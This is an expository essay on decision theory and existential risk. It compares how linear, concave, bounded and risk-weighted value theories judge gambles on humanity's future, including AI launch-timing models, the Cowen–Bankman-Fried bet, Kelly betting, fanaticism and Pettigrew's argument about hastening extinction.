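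A linear theory favours safety over speed because delay loses little value, but that reason does not apply when safety would permanently make the future worse. Forethought describes a world in which small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If survival without the government has a value of 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so on a linear theory the extra risk is worth taking.

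### People weighing their own lives

Someone who cares only about people who already exist would weigh speed against safety differently. Bostrom also discussed this view in 2003. It places little value on a civilisation that begins after everyone now alive has died. If advanced technology might keep existing people alive for billions of subjective years, delay deprives them of most of the life they could have had. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh the risk that existing people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

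In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) quantifies a similar tradeoff. He assumes that each year of using AI would raise consumption per person by 10% and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone. He chose the 1% purely for illustration. Society decides how long to use the AI before switching it off, and if humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption permanently.

Suppose first that wellbeing is logarithmic. Writing c for consumption as a multiple of today's level, it equals

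6 + ln(c)

The 6 comes from Americans valuing a year of their own lives at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption. Another year of AI adds 0.10 to wellbeing and brings an expected loss of 1% of existing wellbeing, which is 0.06 at the start. The gain stays the same while the expected loss rises, and the two become equal when wellbeing reaches 10, after 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. Going from 6 to 10 is worth any gamble with at least a 60% chance of survival, and the chance here is 67%.

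The result is very sensitive to the annual risk. At 2%, using the AI for the first year would lose 0.12 and gain 0.10, so the best policy is never to use it.

Now suppose wellbeing is bounded and equals

7 − 1/c

People today are already at 6, and infinite consumption would only take them to 7. With an annual risk of 1%, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk is 4%. A curve that bends more sharply reduces the acceptable risk to 2%. With wellbeing linear in consumption there would be no stopping point, because each year raises expected consumption by about 9%, though the chance of survival eventually falls towards zero. (Repeated bets of this kind raise problems of their own.)

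Jones also considers a single gamble on AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately. Under logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Under the bounded curve above, the acceptable risk is at most 7%. The limit would be 14% if people otherwise stayed at their current utility of 6, below the ceiling of 7, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway.

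Curing disease changes these results far more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't run into diminishing returns to consumption. If AI halves the death rate and raises growth to 10%, the acceptable one-off risk on the bounded curve rises from 4.9% to 29%. In an example without discounting, Jones points out that doubling everyone's lifespan would double the steady population, and that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for it.

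This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, since Jones's planner is also a utilitarian. But the planner has to choose between using the AI now and never using it. If longer lives will still be available in a century at a much lower risk, the 50% figure no longer applies. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't be reduced any further. Extra wealth also has diminishing returns for his planner, because it makes people richer instead of increasing their number.

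In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what is best for existing people and leaves the impartial perspective for future work. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If every year is equally valuable, the break-even chance of success is 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so launching immediately is better than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97.1%. Even if success added only 20 years, a risk of up to 33.3% would be acceptable.

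Bostrom acknowledges that few people value extra years linearly. Applying the square-root curve to his first example lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 83%. The acceptable risk is still very high because the alternative is to die within decades.

His more useful results concern when to launch, since waiting could make the technology safer. Suppose safety work reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. In his model, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because from then on they are more likely to die while waiting than to be saved by further safety work.

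Some of Bostrom's refinements lengthen these delays. Discounting the future at 3% a year raises the first delay to 2.6 years and the second to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delays fall to zero and 6.7 years. Adding mildly diminishing returns to good years of life raises them to 1.1 and 8.4 years.

With the same rate of safety progress, an impartial theory gives a very different answer. If the prize is a billion years of civilisation, each year of delay loses a billionth of it. Starting from a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile for about 160 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million. This assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, and the best delay is shorter if something does. If waiting carried a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, which superintelligence would remove, the best delay would be about 29 years,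 and the risk at launch would be just under 1%.

Existing people also disagree with one another. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Jones finds that poorer people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption matters more to them. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people want more than long lives for themselves, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. The respondent agreed that people have these wishes, and added that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one. The more strongly existing people want humanity to continue, the closer they would come to the impartial view.

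### Outcomes worse than extinction

So far the worst possible result has had a value of zero. A future full of suffering could be worse than that. If failure has a value of −L instead of zero, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (S + L) / (V + L)

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between one galaxy and a gamble on 20 billion, failure fills all 20 billion galaxies with suffering as bad as the prize is good. On a linear theory, the break-even probability of success rises from 5×10⁻¹¹ to just over 50%. Linear theories count bad outcomes in full as well as good ones, so someone who accepts a tiny chance of success when failure means extinction can be quite careful when failure means a vast dystopia.

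A small chance of such an outcome can also change the decision. In MacAskill's case, suppose that some of the 90% chance of failure is a chance of a dystopia the size of 20 utopias and as bad as they are good. Each percentage point of that chance lowers the gamble's score by 0.2, so a 5% chance lowers it from 2 to 1. If the dystopia is ten times as bad, a 0.5% chance lowers the score by the same amount.

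Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two broader options. A safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On a linear theory, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. If the best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1, the upside-focused option has an expected value of 0.6 and the safety-focused option about 0.05. The safety-focused option is better if the dystopia is more than about 6.5 times as bad as the best future is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible future is much worse than the best one is good, in which case someone with a linear theory may well choose safety.

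If a theory limits how good a future can be and puts common-sense utopia at 0.8, the safety-focused option is better, at 0.77 to 0.6, even when the dystopia is only as bad as the best future is good. But a limit on how good a future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. Forethought imagines a future in which the whole solar system's resources support beings in excruciating pain. A new technology might bring a painless end before this begins, but if it fails there will be ten times as many victims. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when its chance of success is above 90%. Forethought finds this linear treatment of suffering fairly plausible, even for people who doubt that a utopia ten times the size is close to ten times as good.

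If a theory limits how good the future can be but not how bad, and common-sense utopia is already close to that limit, a dystopia using all 10²² stars could be more than 10²² times as bad as any future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a dystopia would then make extinction better than survival. On any theory, the argument for safety in *Astronomical Waste* depends on the future being good in expectation, and Bostrom explicitly assumes that future lives would be worth living.

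The table gives examples of gambles that are and aren't worth taking on each kind of view. Failure means extinction unless otherwise noted.

| What the chooser values | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, linearly | A 10% chance of 20 utopias instead of one for certain | One percentage point more extinction risk to expand a century sooner; an even chance of 20 utopias or an equally bad dystopia |
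| Total wellbeing, on the square-root curve | A 0.001% chance of 10²² utopias instead of one | A 10% chance of 20 utopias instead of one |
| Total wellbeing, on the logarithmic curve | A 2% chance of 10²² utopias instead of one | A 0.001% chance of 10²² utopias instead of one |
| Total wellbeing, with a low ceiling (k = 1 utopia) | A 90% chance of 20 utopias instead of one | A 50% chance of any number of utopias instead of one |
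| Existing people's years of life, linearly | A 10% chance of living 1,400 more years instead of 40 | A 10% chance of a utopia with 20 times as many people and no longer lives |
| Existing people's consumption, on the logarithmic curve | A 67% chance of 55 times today's consumption | Any use of AI that adds 10% growth and 2% extinction risk a year |
| Existing people's consumption, on Jones's bounded curve | A 96% chance of 57% more consumption | An 85% chance of infinite consumption |

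## Repeated bets, tiny probabilities and aversion to risk itself

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered a hypothetical bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give his fortune away. The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. In the interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

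Bankman-Fried's one real caveat was that the two Earths mustn't interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. He named no round at which he would stop. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence".

On a linear theory, each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After n rounds, the chance that anything survives is 0.51ⁿ, and if it does, there are 2ⁿ Earths.

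| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 34 billion | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10²⁹ | about 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Cowen was right that repeated play would almost certainly destroy the world, even though it would raise the average outcome, as Bankman-Fried held. Risk neutrality has a further problem if the game has no last round. Playing one more round is always better on average than stopping, so there is no best time to stop. Someone who judges each round on its merits therefore never stops, which is the worst plan available because the world then ends with probability 1.

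Even slightly diminishing returns are enough to make someone refuse the bet at 51%. If value grows as x^a, the bet is worth taking only when a is above 0.97. But diminishing returns don't remove the problem at better odds. With a 75% chance of doubling, someone with square-root returns gains about 6% in expected value each round, so she keeps playing too, and her chance of surviving ten rounds is below 6%.

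The danger comes from staking everything on the same coin flips. Suppose there were a billion Earths and each made the 51% bet independently. After ten rounds there would almost certainly be about 1.22 billion Earths, though more than 99.8% of the original ones would be gone. A total utilitarian should welcome this even if she is averse to risk, because the total is hardly in doubt. Anyone who still objects must object to what happens to the people on the Earths that disappear.

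### Growth and expected value

Gamblers who want to stay in the game don't stake everything they have. The usual rule for how much to stake comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them. The wire sometimes garbles a result, so the gambler's tip is right with probability q. He bets at even money and stakes the same fraction f of his capital each time. After W wins and L losses he has

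capital = starting capital × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over a long run, the share of wins settles down to q, so the logarithm of his capital grows at a rate per bet of

q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

This rate is highest when f = 2q − 1. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning should therefore stake 2% of his capital, and one with a 75% chance should stake half.

The table shows 20 bets at 75%, starting with 1 unit.

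| Share staked each time | Expected capital | Median capital | Chance of ending with less than 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 6.7 | 4% |
| 50% (Kelly) | 87 | 14 | 10% |
| 75% | 584 | 4.3 | 38% |
| 100% | 3,325 | 0 | 99.7% |

Expected capital keeps rising as the gambler stakes more, but median capital peaks at Kelly's fraction. Kelly knew that staking everything maximises expected capital, but said this would be little comfort to a gambler who was probably broke. He also said that his rule had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money, and that the logarithm appears because winnings compound. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet.

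*Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, by Constantin, quotes at length a 2020 Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried argued against Kelly's rule. He imagined having $100,000 and a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly's rule he would stake about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000, because he wanted money for problems that cost trillions to solve, so his utility was close to linear. The larger stake makes his expected wealth about five times higher. But if he could repeat the bet and staked half his money every time, his long-run growth would be about 26% per bet, compared with 82% under Kelly's rule.

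Constantin replies that he misunderstood the rule, since Kelly derived it from repeated betting and never assumed logarithmic utility. This is correct about Kelly, but it gives a risk-neutral person no reason to follow the rule. Constantin accepts that staking everything maximises expected money even over many bets, but objects that extremely improbable outcomes then dominate the decision. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues instead that the best reasons for using the rule do depend on having logarithmic utility.

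The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point against Kelly's followers for decades. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule in practice but concedes that it maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility. The rule also does not guarantee a good result in any finite run. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets each, with a 14% advantage on every bet. Kelly's rule multiplied the starting money more than a hundredfold in 166 of the simulations, but in the worst one it turned $1,000 into $18.

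Kelly's rule also can't help much with Cowen's bet, because the bet stakes the whole world and nobody can stake just 2% of it. Taken literally, the rule would have a gambler refuse any chance of losing everything, since it maximises the expected logarithm of capital and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But nobody refuses every risk to humanity's survival when doing so would, say, slightly slow the economy.

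FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried had used customers' funds for trading. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had interviewed him as a model of ambitious altruism, withdrew its endorsement. Constantin thinks FTX took risks in the way Bankman-Fried had advocated. Even if so, the fraud is poor evidence about whether twice as many happy lives are twice as good.

### The St Petersburg game

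Cowen's bet resembles the St Petersburg game, an older puzzle for which Bernoulli and Cramer proposed their curves. As *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes it, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and if that happens on toss N, the player wins 2^N. The chance of this is 1 in 2^N, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected payout. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected payout is infinite.

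If the prizes are common-sense utopias, one play is worth more than any finite number of utopias on a linear theory, although the player has a 50% chance of winning only two. The same game is worth as much as 5.8 guaranteed utopias on the square-root curve, 4.3 on the logarithmic curve, and 2.6 on the bounded curve with k = 1. But prizes of 4^N utopias make the game infinitely valuable on the square-root curve, and prizes that grow fast enough do the same on the logarithmic one. Only a ceiling on value keeps the game's value finite however fast the prizes grow.

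Physics provides that ceiling only for someone who is certain about the limit. If no prize can exceed the 10²² stars within reach, the game is worth about 74 utopias even on a linear theory, which is a lot to give up for such a gamble. But someone who gives even a tiny probability to physics that allows unlimited value still faces the original game.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that avoiding fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous prizes has drawbacks of its own, even though such fanaticism looks like a fault that any sensible theory should avoid. Their argument uses a sequence of gambles, and the numbers here are only an example.

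A 99% chance of 1,000 utopias, with extinction otherwise, seems better than one utopia for certain, since the prize is a thousand times larger and the added risk is only 1%. Multiplying the chance of winning by 0.99 again, to get 98.01%, and the prize by 1,000 again also looks like an improvement. (Anyone who thinks a thousandfold increase is too small can choose a larger one at each step.) After 2,300 steps, the chance of winning is about 1 in 11 billion and the prize is at least 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ utopias.

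If every step is an improvement, and if anything better than an improvement is itself an improvement, the last gamble must be better than the sure utopia. There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept the last gamble. A theory that does this is reckless, because it gives up a sure good of any size for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous.
- Reject one of the steps, however large its prize. Such a theory is timid, as Ben's is if it puts a ceiling on value.
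- Accept every step but still prefer the sure utopia to the last gamble. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that an improvement on an improvement is always an improvement on the original.

Under the linear and square-root curves, every step is worth taking. Under the logarithmic curve, a thousandfold increase in the prize stops being enough at about the hundredth step, but a sufficiently larger increase would be, so this curve is reckless too. Under the bounded curve with k = 1, the first step is worth taking because it raises expected value from 0.63 to 0.99, but the second would lower it to 0.98. From then on, no increase in the prize can justify a 1% reduction in the chance of getting it.

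Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of both faults. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party celebrating a lottery win that hasn't happened yet. Both choices are easy to condemn because the prizes are modest. The paradox arises because the theory sets no limit on the size of the prize.

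Treating very small probabilities as zero is a popular compromise, but it is a form of timidity. If the cutoff is one in a billion, the sequence crosses it at step 2,062, where a 1% reduction in the chance of winning turns an enormously valuable gamble into a worthless one. Giving up transitivity also has a problem. Someone who did might pay a small fee for every step and then pay again to return to the sure utopia, ending up where she began but with less money.

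### The case for fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that recklessness is the best of these options. Its main example is Dyson's Wager. You can donate either to a charity that will certainly save a life, or to speculative research on whether computers made of positronium could support life indefinitely. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* explains that there is some tiny chance your donation to the research would create arbitrarily many blissful lives. If that chance is 10⁻²⁰ and the donation would create 10³⁰ lives, it is worth ten billion lives in expectation.

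Wilkinson accepts that choosing the research seems wrong, but argues that refusing on principle is worse. Refusing means rejecting trade-offs like the steps above, which look very attractive on their own. Another problem is inconsistency between gambles with the same structure. On the bounded curve with k = 1, one unit for certain is better than an even chance of 3, but 0.01 units for certain is worse than an even chance of 0.03, even though the odds and the ratio between the prizes are the same. Wilkinson argues that the only way to avoid such inconsistency is to let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects.

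His other two objections concern information. A non-fanatical ranking can depend on events in ancient Egypt that no choice now affects, the problem Ben faced earlier. It can also lead someone to prefer the safe option today even though she knows that, whatever historians discover about ancient Egypt, she will then prefer the long shot.

The bounded curve used in the tables avoids the Egyptian problem because adding the same quantity to every outcome never changes how the curve ranks gambles, so ancient happiness makes no difference. But if the curve extends below zero, it has no lower limit, and a theory that uses it is extremely fanatical about preventing dystopias, even though it avoids fanaticism about utopias. A society containing 10 units of misery scores about −22,000, while no amount of happiness can score above 1.

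Unlimited value creates a similar problem involving information. Suppose a person holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game and can exchange it for a ticket in a separate one. The first ticket will pay a finite amount, and on a linear theory an unplayed game is worth more than any finite amount. So she knows that once the first game has been played, she will want to exchange, whatever the result. This seems to give her reason to exchange now. But the two tickets offer the same prizes at the same odds, so neither can be better than the other.

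The standard expected-utility axioms rule out this conflict for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Extending the same reasoning to infinitely many outcomes is natural, but it makes a theory with unlimited value contradict itself. Continuity also fails, because even a tiny chance of playing the game is better than a sure utopia, so no probability of playing makes the two equally good. A defender of unlimited value can say that her theory doesn't cover such gambles, but fanatics have less reason than anyone to ignore remote possibilities. Bankman-Fried himself told Cowen that expected value calculations go wrong when infinities appear and that nobody had a good account of them.

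Wilkinson's argument makes fanaticism more defensible than it first appears, and shows that avoiding it by capping value has drawbacks of its own. The argument isn't decisive, because his last objection to non-fanatical theories applies in much the same way to theories that allow unlimited value.

### Linear value without risk neutrality

Everything so far assumes that a person should maximise expected value. Carla thought that 3 units would do three times as much good as 1, but she still turned down an even chance of getting 3. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this choice.

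Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates aversion to risk itself with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 species. The other will show her 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and the odds are even. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, but it seems quite reasonable for Sheila to choose the first.

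On Buchak's theory, a person has a value for each outcome, a probability for each outcome, and a *risk function* R, which turns probabilities into weights. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R rises continuously in between. For three outcomes, from the worst u₁ to the best u₃, the score of a gamble is

u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is certain to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², she gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability, which makes her risk-averse.

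An agent with R(p) = p² refuses Cowen's bet, because it scores 0.51² × 2 = 0.52, while keeping one Earth scores 1. She would need about a 71% chance of doubling the world to accept. She also refuses Carla's gamble, which scores 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 against 1, while still counting 3 units as three times as good as one.

For gambles between one prize and extinction, this risk function gives the same break-even probabilities as the square-root curve. Buchak's theory therefore doesn't prevent fanaticism if value is unlimited. A large enough prize still makes up for any tiny probability, although it has to be larger than it would without risk aversion.

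The two approaches differ when the chooser already has a lot. If she has 1,000 units, the square-root curve is nearly straight at that point, so she prefers an even chance of 3 more units to a certain 1 more. On Buchak's theory with R(p) = p², the 1,000 units make no difference, and she still refuses the gamble.

They also differ over independence, the axiom that shared components shouldn't affect a preference. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe a version of a famous counterexample by the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a small benefit is worth 1 and a large one is worth 10. The first choice is between the small benefit for certain and a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing. With R(p) = p², the sure benefit scores 1 and the gamble 0.981. The second choice is between a 2% chance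 of the small benefit, which scores 0.0004, and a 1% chance of the large one, which scores higher at 0.001.

The two choices differ only in the other 98% of cases, where both options give the small benefit in the first choice and nothing in the second. Someone who satisfies independence must ignore those cases, so she would choose the chance of the large benefit both times. Many people show the pattern that Buchak's theory allows, and expected utility alone cannot reproduce it, whatever values are assigned to the benefits. The main dispute about her theory is whether this pattern is evidence against the axiom or evidence of a common mistake.

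A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, Pettigrew's online version of his paper, suggested that regret explains the pattern. On this view, getting nothing is worse if you could have had something for certain, so the outcomes aren't the same. That may be right about Sheila, who could regret her choice if she found the reserve empty, but it can't justify refusing Cowen's bet, because nobody would be left to regret losing it.

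### When the cautious choice is extinction

In Cowen's bet the worst outcome is that everything disappears, so a risk-averse person protects the world. Pettigrew pointed out that if something worse than extinction is possible, risk aversion can instead favour *hastening* extinction.

His model has four futures, and its unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life. The probabilities are deliberately rough.

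| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but short | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that raises it by the same amount through a painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other outcomes adjust in proportion. Preventing extinction clearly has the higher expected value. Donating to prevent it adds about a billion years of excellent life in expectation, while saving a hundred children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years.

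Now suppose that R(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate. Sheila would then prefer 36 species for certain to an even chance of 100. The weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because it is the best outcome and very unlikely. The weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, and the donation that hastens extinction scores higher than doing nothing, which scores higher than preventing extinction.

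This result is very sensitive to the chance of misery. A commenter doubted that a long miserable future was nearly as likely as 1 in 10 million, and Pettigrew replied that greater risk aversion would still favour extinction at lower probabilities. That is true in his model, but the risk aversion required becomes absurd. If the chance of misery is 1 in a billion, the exponent has to be about 230 instead of 1.5. Someone that cautious would prefer 11 species for certain to a 99% chance of 100. At more ordinary levels of risk aversion, the nearly certain middling future outweighs the misery, and preventing extinction is better.

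Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were. He imagines eight roped climbers at a dangerous point on a mountain. They all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three would rather turn back. The leader can't consult the others, and Pettigrew thinks she should descend. On his view, someone whose choice might harm others should combine those people's attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Buchak had proposed a stricter rule, on which, unless we know otherwise, we should assume that a person is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be.

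Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to this way of choosing for future people. Pettigrew discusses his objections in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) with an example of two people, Asa and Bea. One option gives each of them 2 units of wellbeing. The other gives 5 to one and nothing to the other, and the stock market determines who gets the 5. Both are cautious and prefer the first option, but the second always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so a total utilitarian must choose it, even when following a rule meant to respect their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew answers that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to them, since the total view already determines what counts as a good outcome. This is consistent, but it greatly weakens the support he can draw from the climbers' case, in which the leader seemed to owe the climbers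 a decision they could accept.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent would explain the intuition about the climbers more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Future people raise another difficulty, because our choices affect who they will be and how cautious they are. Suppose that a child born to you now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious, while a different child born in ten years would certainly have a satisfactory life and grow up loving risk. Under the rule, either choice is wrong, because the first child's caution implies that you should have waited and the second child's love of risk implies that you shouldn't have.

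They also doubt that hastening extinction is a good way to prevent misery. Working against permanent totalitarianism, for example, could make the miserable future less likely and better ones more likely, which is an improvement at any level of risk aversion. People are very unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, so extinction would realistically come from things like war and engineered disease, which could leave survivors worse off.

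Another example shows how strange the cautious choice can be. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and one other planet will both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100. With R(p) = p², the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting could stop a gamble that the chooser considers too risky, but it also adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. For a similar reason, people should sometimes turn down free information, according to Buchak's theory.

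Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction. He says many people will take his argument to refute the total view or the consequentialism behind it, and he remains agnostic. Buchak drew different conclusions from her own theory in a 2019 lecture, which Pettigrew describes in an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. She argued that money should go first to averting extinction, then to improving the health of people alive today, and then to raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

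## Why a theory with diminishing value can act as a linear one in a large universe

The earlier break-even chances for common-sense utopia left out any life elsewhere in the universe. Ben thinks happy lives add less value when there are already many. If his theory covers the whole universe, he has to count the background population, which is everyone whose existence and wellbeing our choices cannot change. If they already account for most of the good in the universe, nothing humanity does can move the total far along Ben's curve. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so Ben may have to gamble like a total utilitarian.

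Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this argument. They hold that a theory that caps the value of the whole universe is approximately linear in practice, because even all of humanity can make only a tiny difference to such a large total.

### A short stretch of the curve

Suppose value is the natural logarithm of the total quantity of good in the universe. If the universe already contains 1 unit, adding 2 units raises value by ln(3) = 1.10 and adding 1 unit raises it by ln(2) = 0.69, so adding 2 is worth 1.58 times as much as adding 1. If it already contains a million units, adding 1,000 is worth 999.5 times as much as adding 1, which is close to the ratio of 1,000 that a linear theory would give.

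The table applies this to MacAskill's choice between one common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble that yields either 20 such utopias or extinction. It shows the chance of success at which the two options are equally good, for different amounts of good already in the rest of the universe, measured in utopias. On a linear theory, that chance is always 5%.

| Background (utopias) | ln x | √x | x/(1+x) | 1 − e^(−x) |
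|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 6.7% | 13% | 63% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 63% |

If a thousand other utopias exist, someone with any of the first three curves should accept MacAskill's 10% chance. One of those curves, x/(1+x), can never exceed 1, so a ceiling on value doesn't rule out accepting the gamble.

The background has to be large compared with both the sure outcome and the prize. If the prize is 10²² utopias and the background is 1,000, the break-even chance on the logarithmic curve is still about 0.002%, so the 0.001% chance in the report's opening choice is too low to justify the gamble. The break-even chance comes close to the linear one, 10⁻²², only when the background is well above 10²² utopias.

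### A curve that never straightens

The last column of the table doesn't move at all. On the bounded curve v = 1 − e^(−x/k), adding x units to a background of B raises value by

[1 − e^(−(B+x)/k)] − [1 − e^(−B/k)]

= e^(−B/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k))

The factor e^(−B/k) is the same for every option, so a larger background shrinks all differences in value by the same proportion and doesn't change any choice between gambles. Someone with k = 1 utopia who needs a 63% chance when humanity is alone also needs a 63% chance among a trillion alien civilisations.

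This is a counterexample to the general argument, and it shows what the argument overlooks. Any differentiable curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, but humanity's stakes don't get smaller as the background grows. They have to be small beside the distance over which the curve bends. For a modest addition x,

v(B + x) − v(B) ≈ v′(B) × x × (1 − x/2D), where D = −v′(B)/v″(B)

D is the inverse of Pratt's measure of risk aversion. The curve is close to linear for us if everything we could add is much smaller than D. D equals B on the logarithmic curve and 2B on the square-root curve, so both are close to linear for us if the background is large enough. On the exponential curve, D equals k whatever the size of B. That curve is close to linear for us only if k is enormous, and then it would be close to linear in an empty universe too.

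The slope also has to stay above zero. If happy lives beyond a certain number added no value, as Cramer supposed of money, and the universe already contained that many, nothing humanity did would have positive value.

Among smooth curves with constant or diminishing returns, only the linear and exponential ones let Ben ignore a known background entirely. But the exponential curve fits badly with his reason for caution. If extra lives matter less when there are already many, then presumably losing one civilisation also matters less when a trillion others are flourishing. The exponential curve makes him just as unwilling to gamble with humanity's future whether or not those others exist. Someone who finds that right probably cares about what humanity itself contributes, and so holds a different kind of theory.

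### The average view in company

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) proved similar results for theories of population. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching the idea in a 2014 blog post. Their simplest case is the average view, which looks far from linear.

Let the background contain N beings with average wellbeing c, and suppose we add n people with wellbeing w. The average changes by

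(Nc + nw)/(N + n) − c = n(w − c)/(N + n)

If N is far larger than any n we could choose, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The average view then ranks options by n(w − c), as the critical-level view does when the critical level is the background's average. Doubling the number of people we add doubles the effect.

Their theorem shows that if the critical-level view prefers one population to another, the average view does too once the background population is large enough, provided the background's average welfare stays fixed. The ratios between differences in value also converge, which is the result that matters for gambles. How large the background must be depends on the options, and the theorem covers only finite populations.

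The background population needn't always be very large. In one of their examples, 10 billion people have wellbeing 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with wellbeing 1.5. If nobody else exists, then on the average view it is better to raise the 10 billion, however many new people we could create. But if we could create 100 billion new people, a background of slightly over 4 billion beings with average wellbeing zero is enough to make creating them better.

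Variable-value views approach the same critical-level view if the weight they give to population size levels off and value rises smoothly with average wellbeing. No single threshold applies to all of them, because a variable-value view can behave like the total view up to any given population size.

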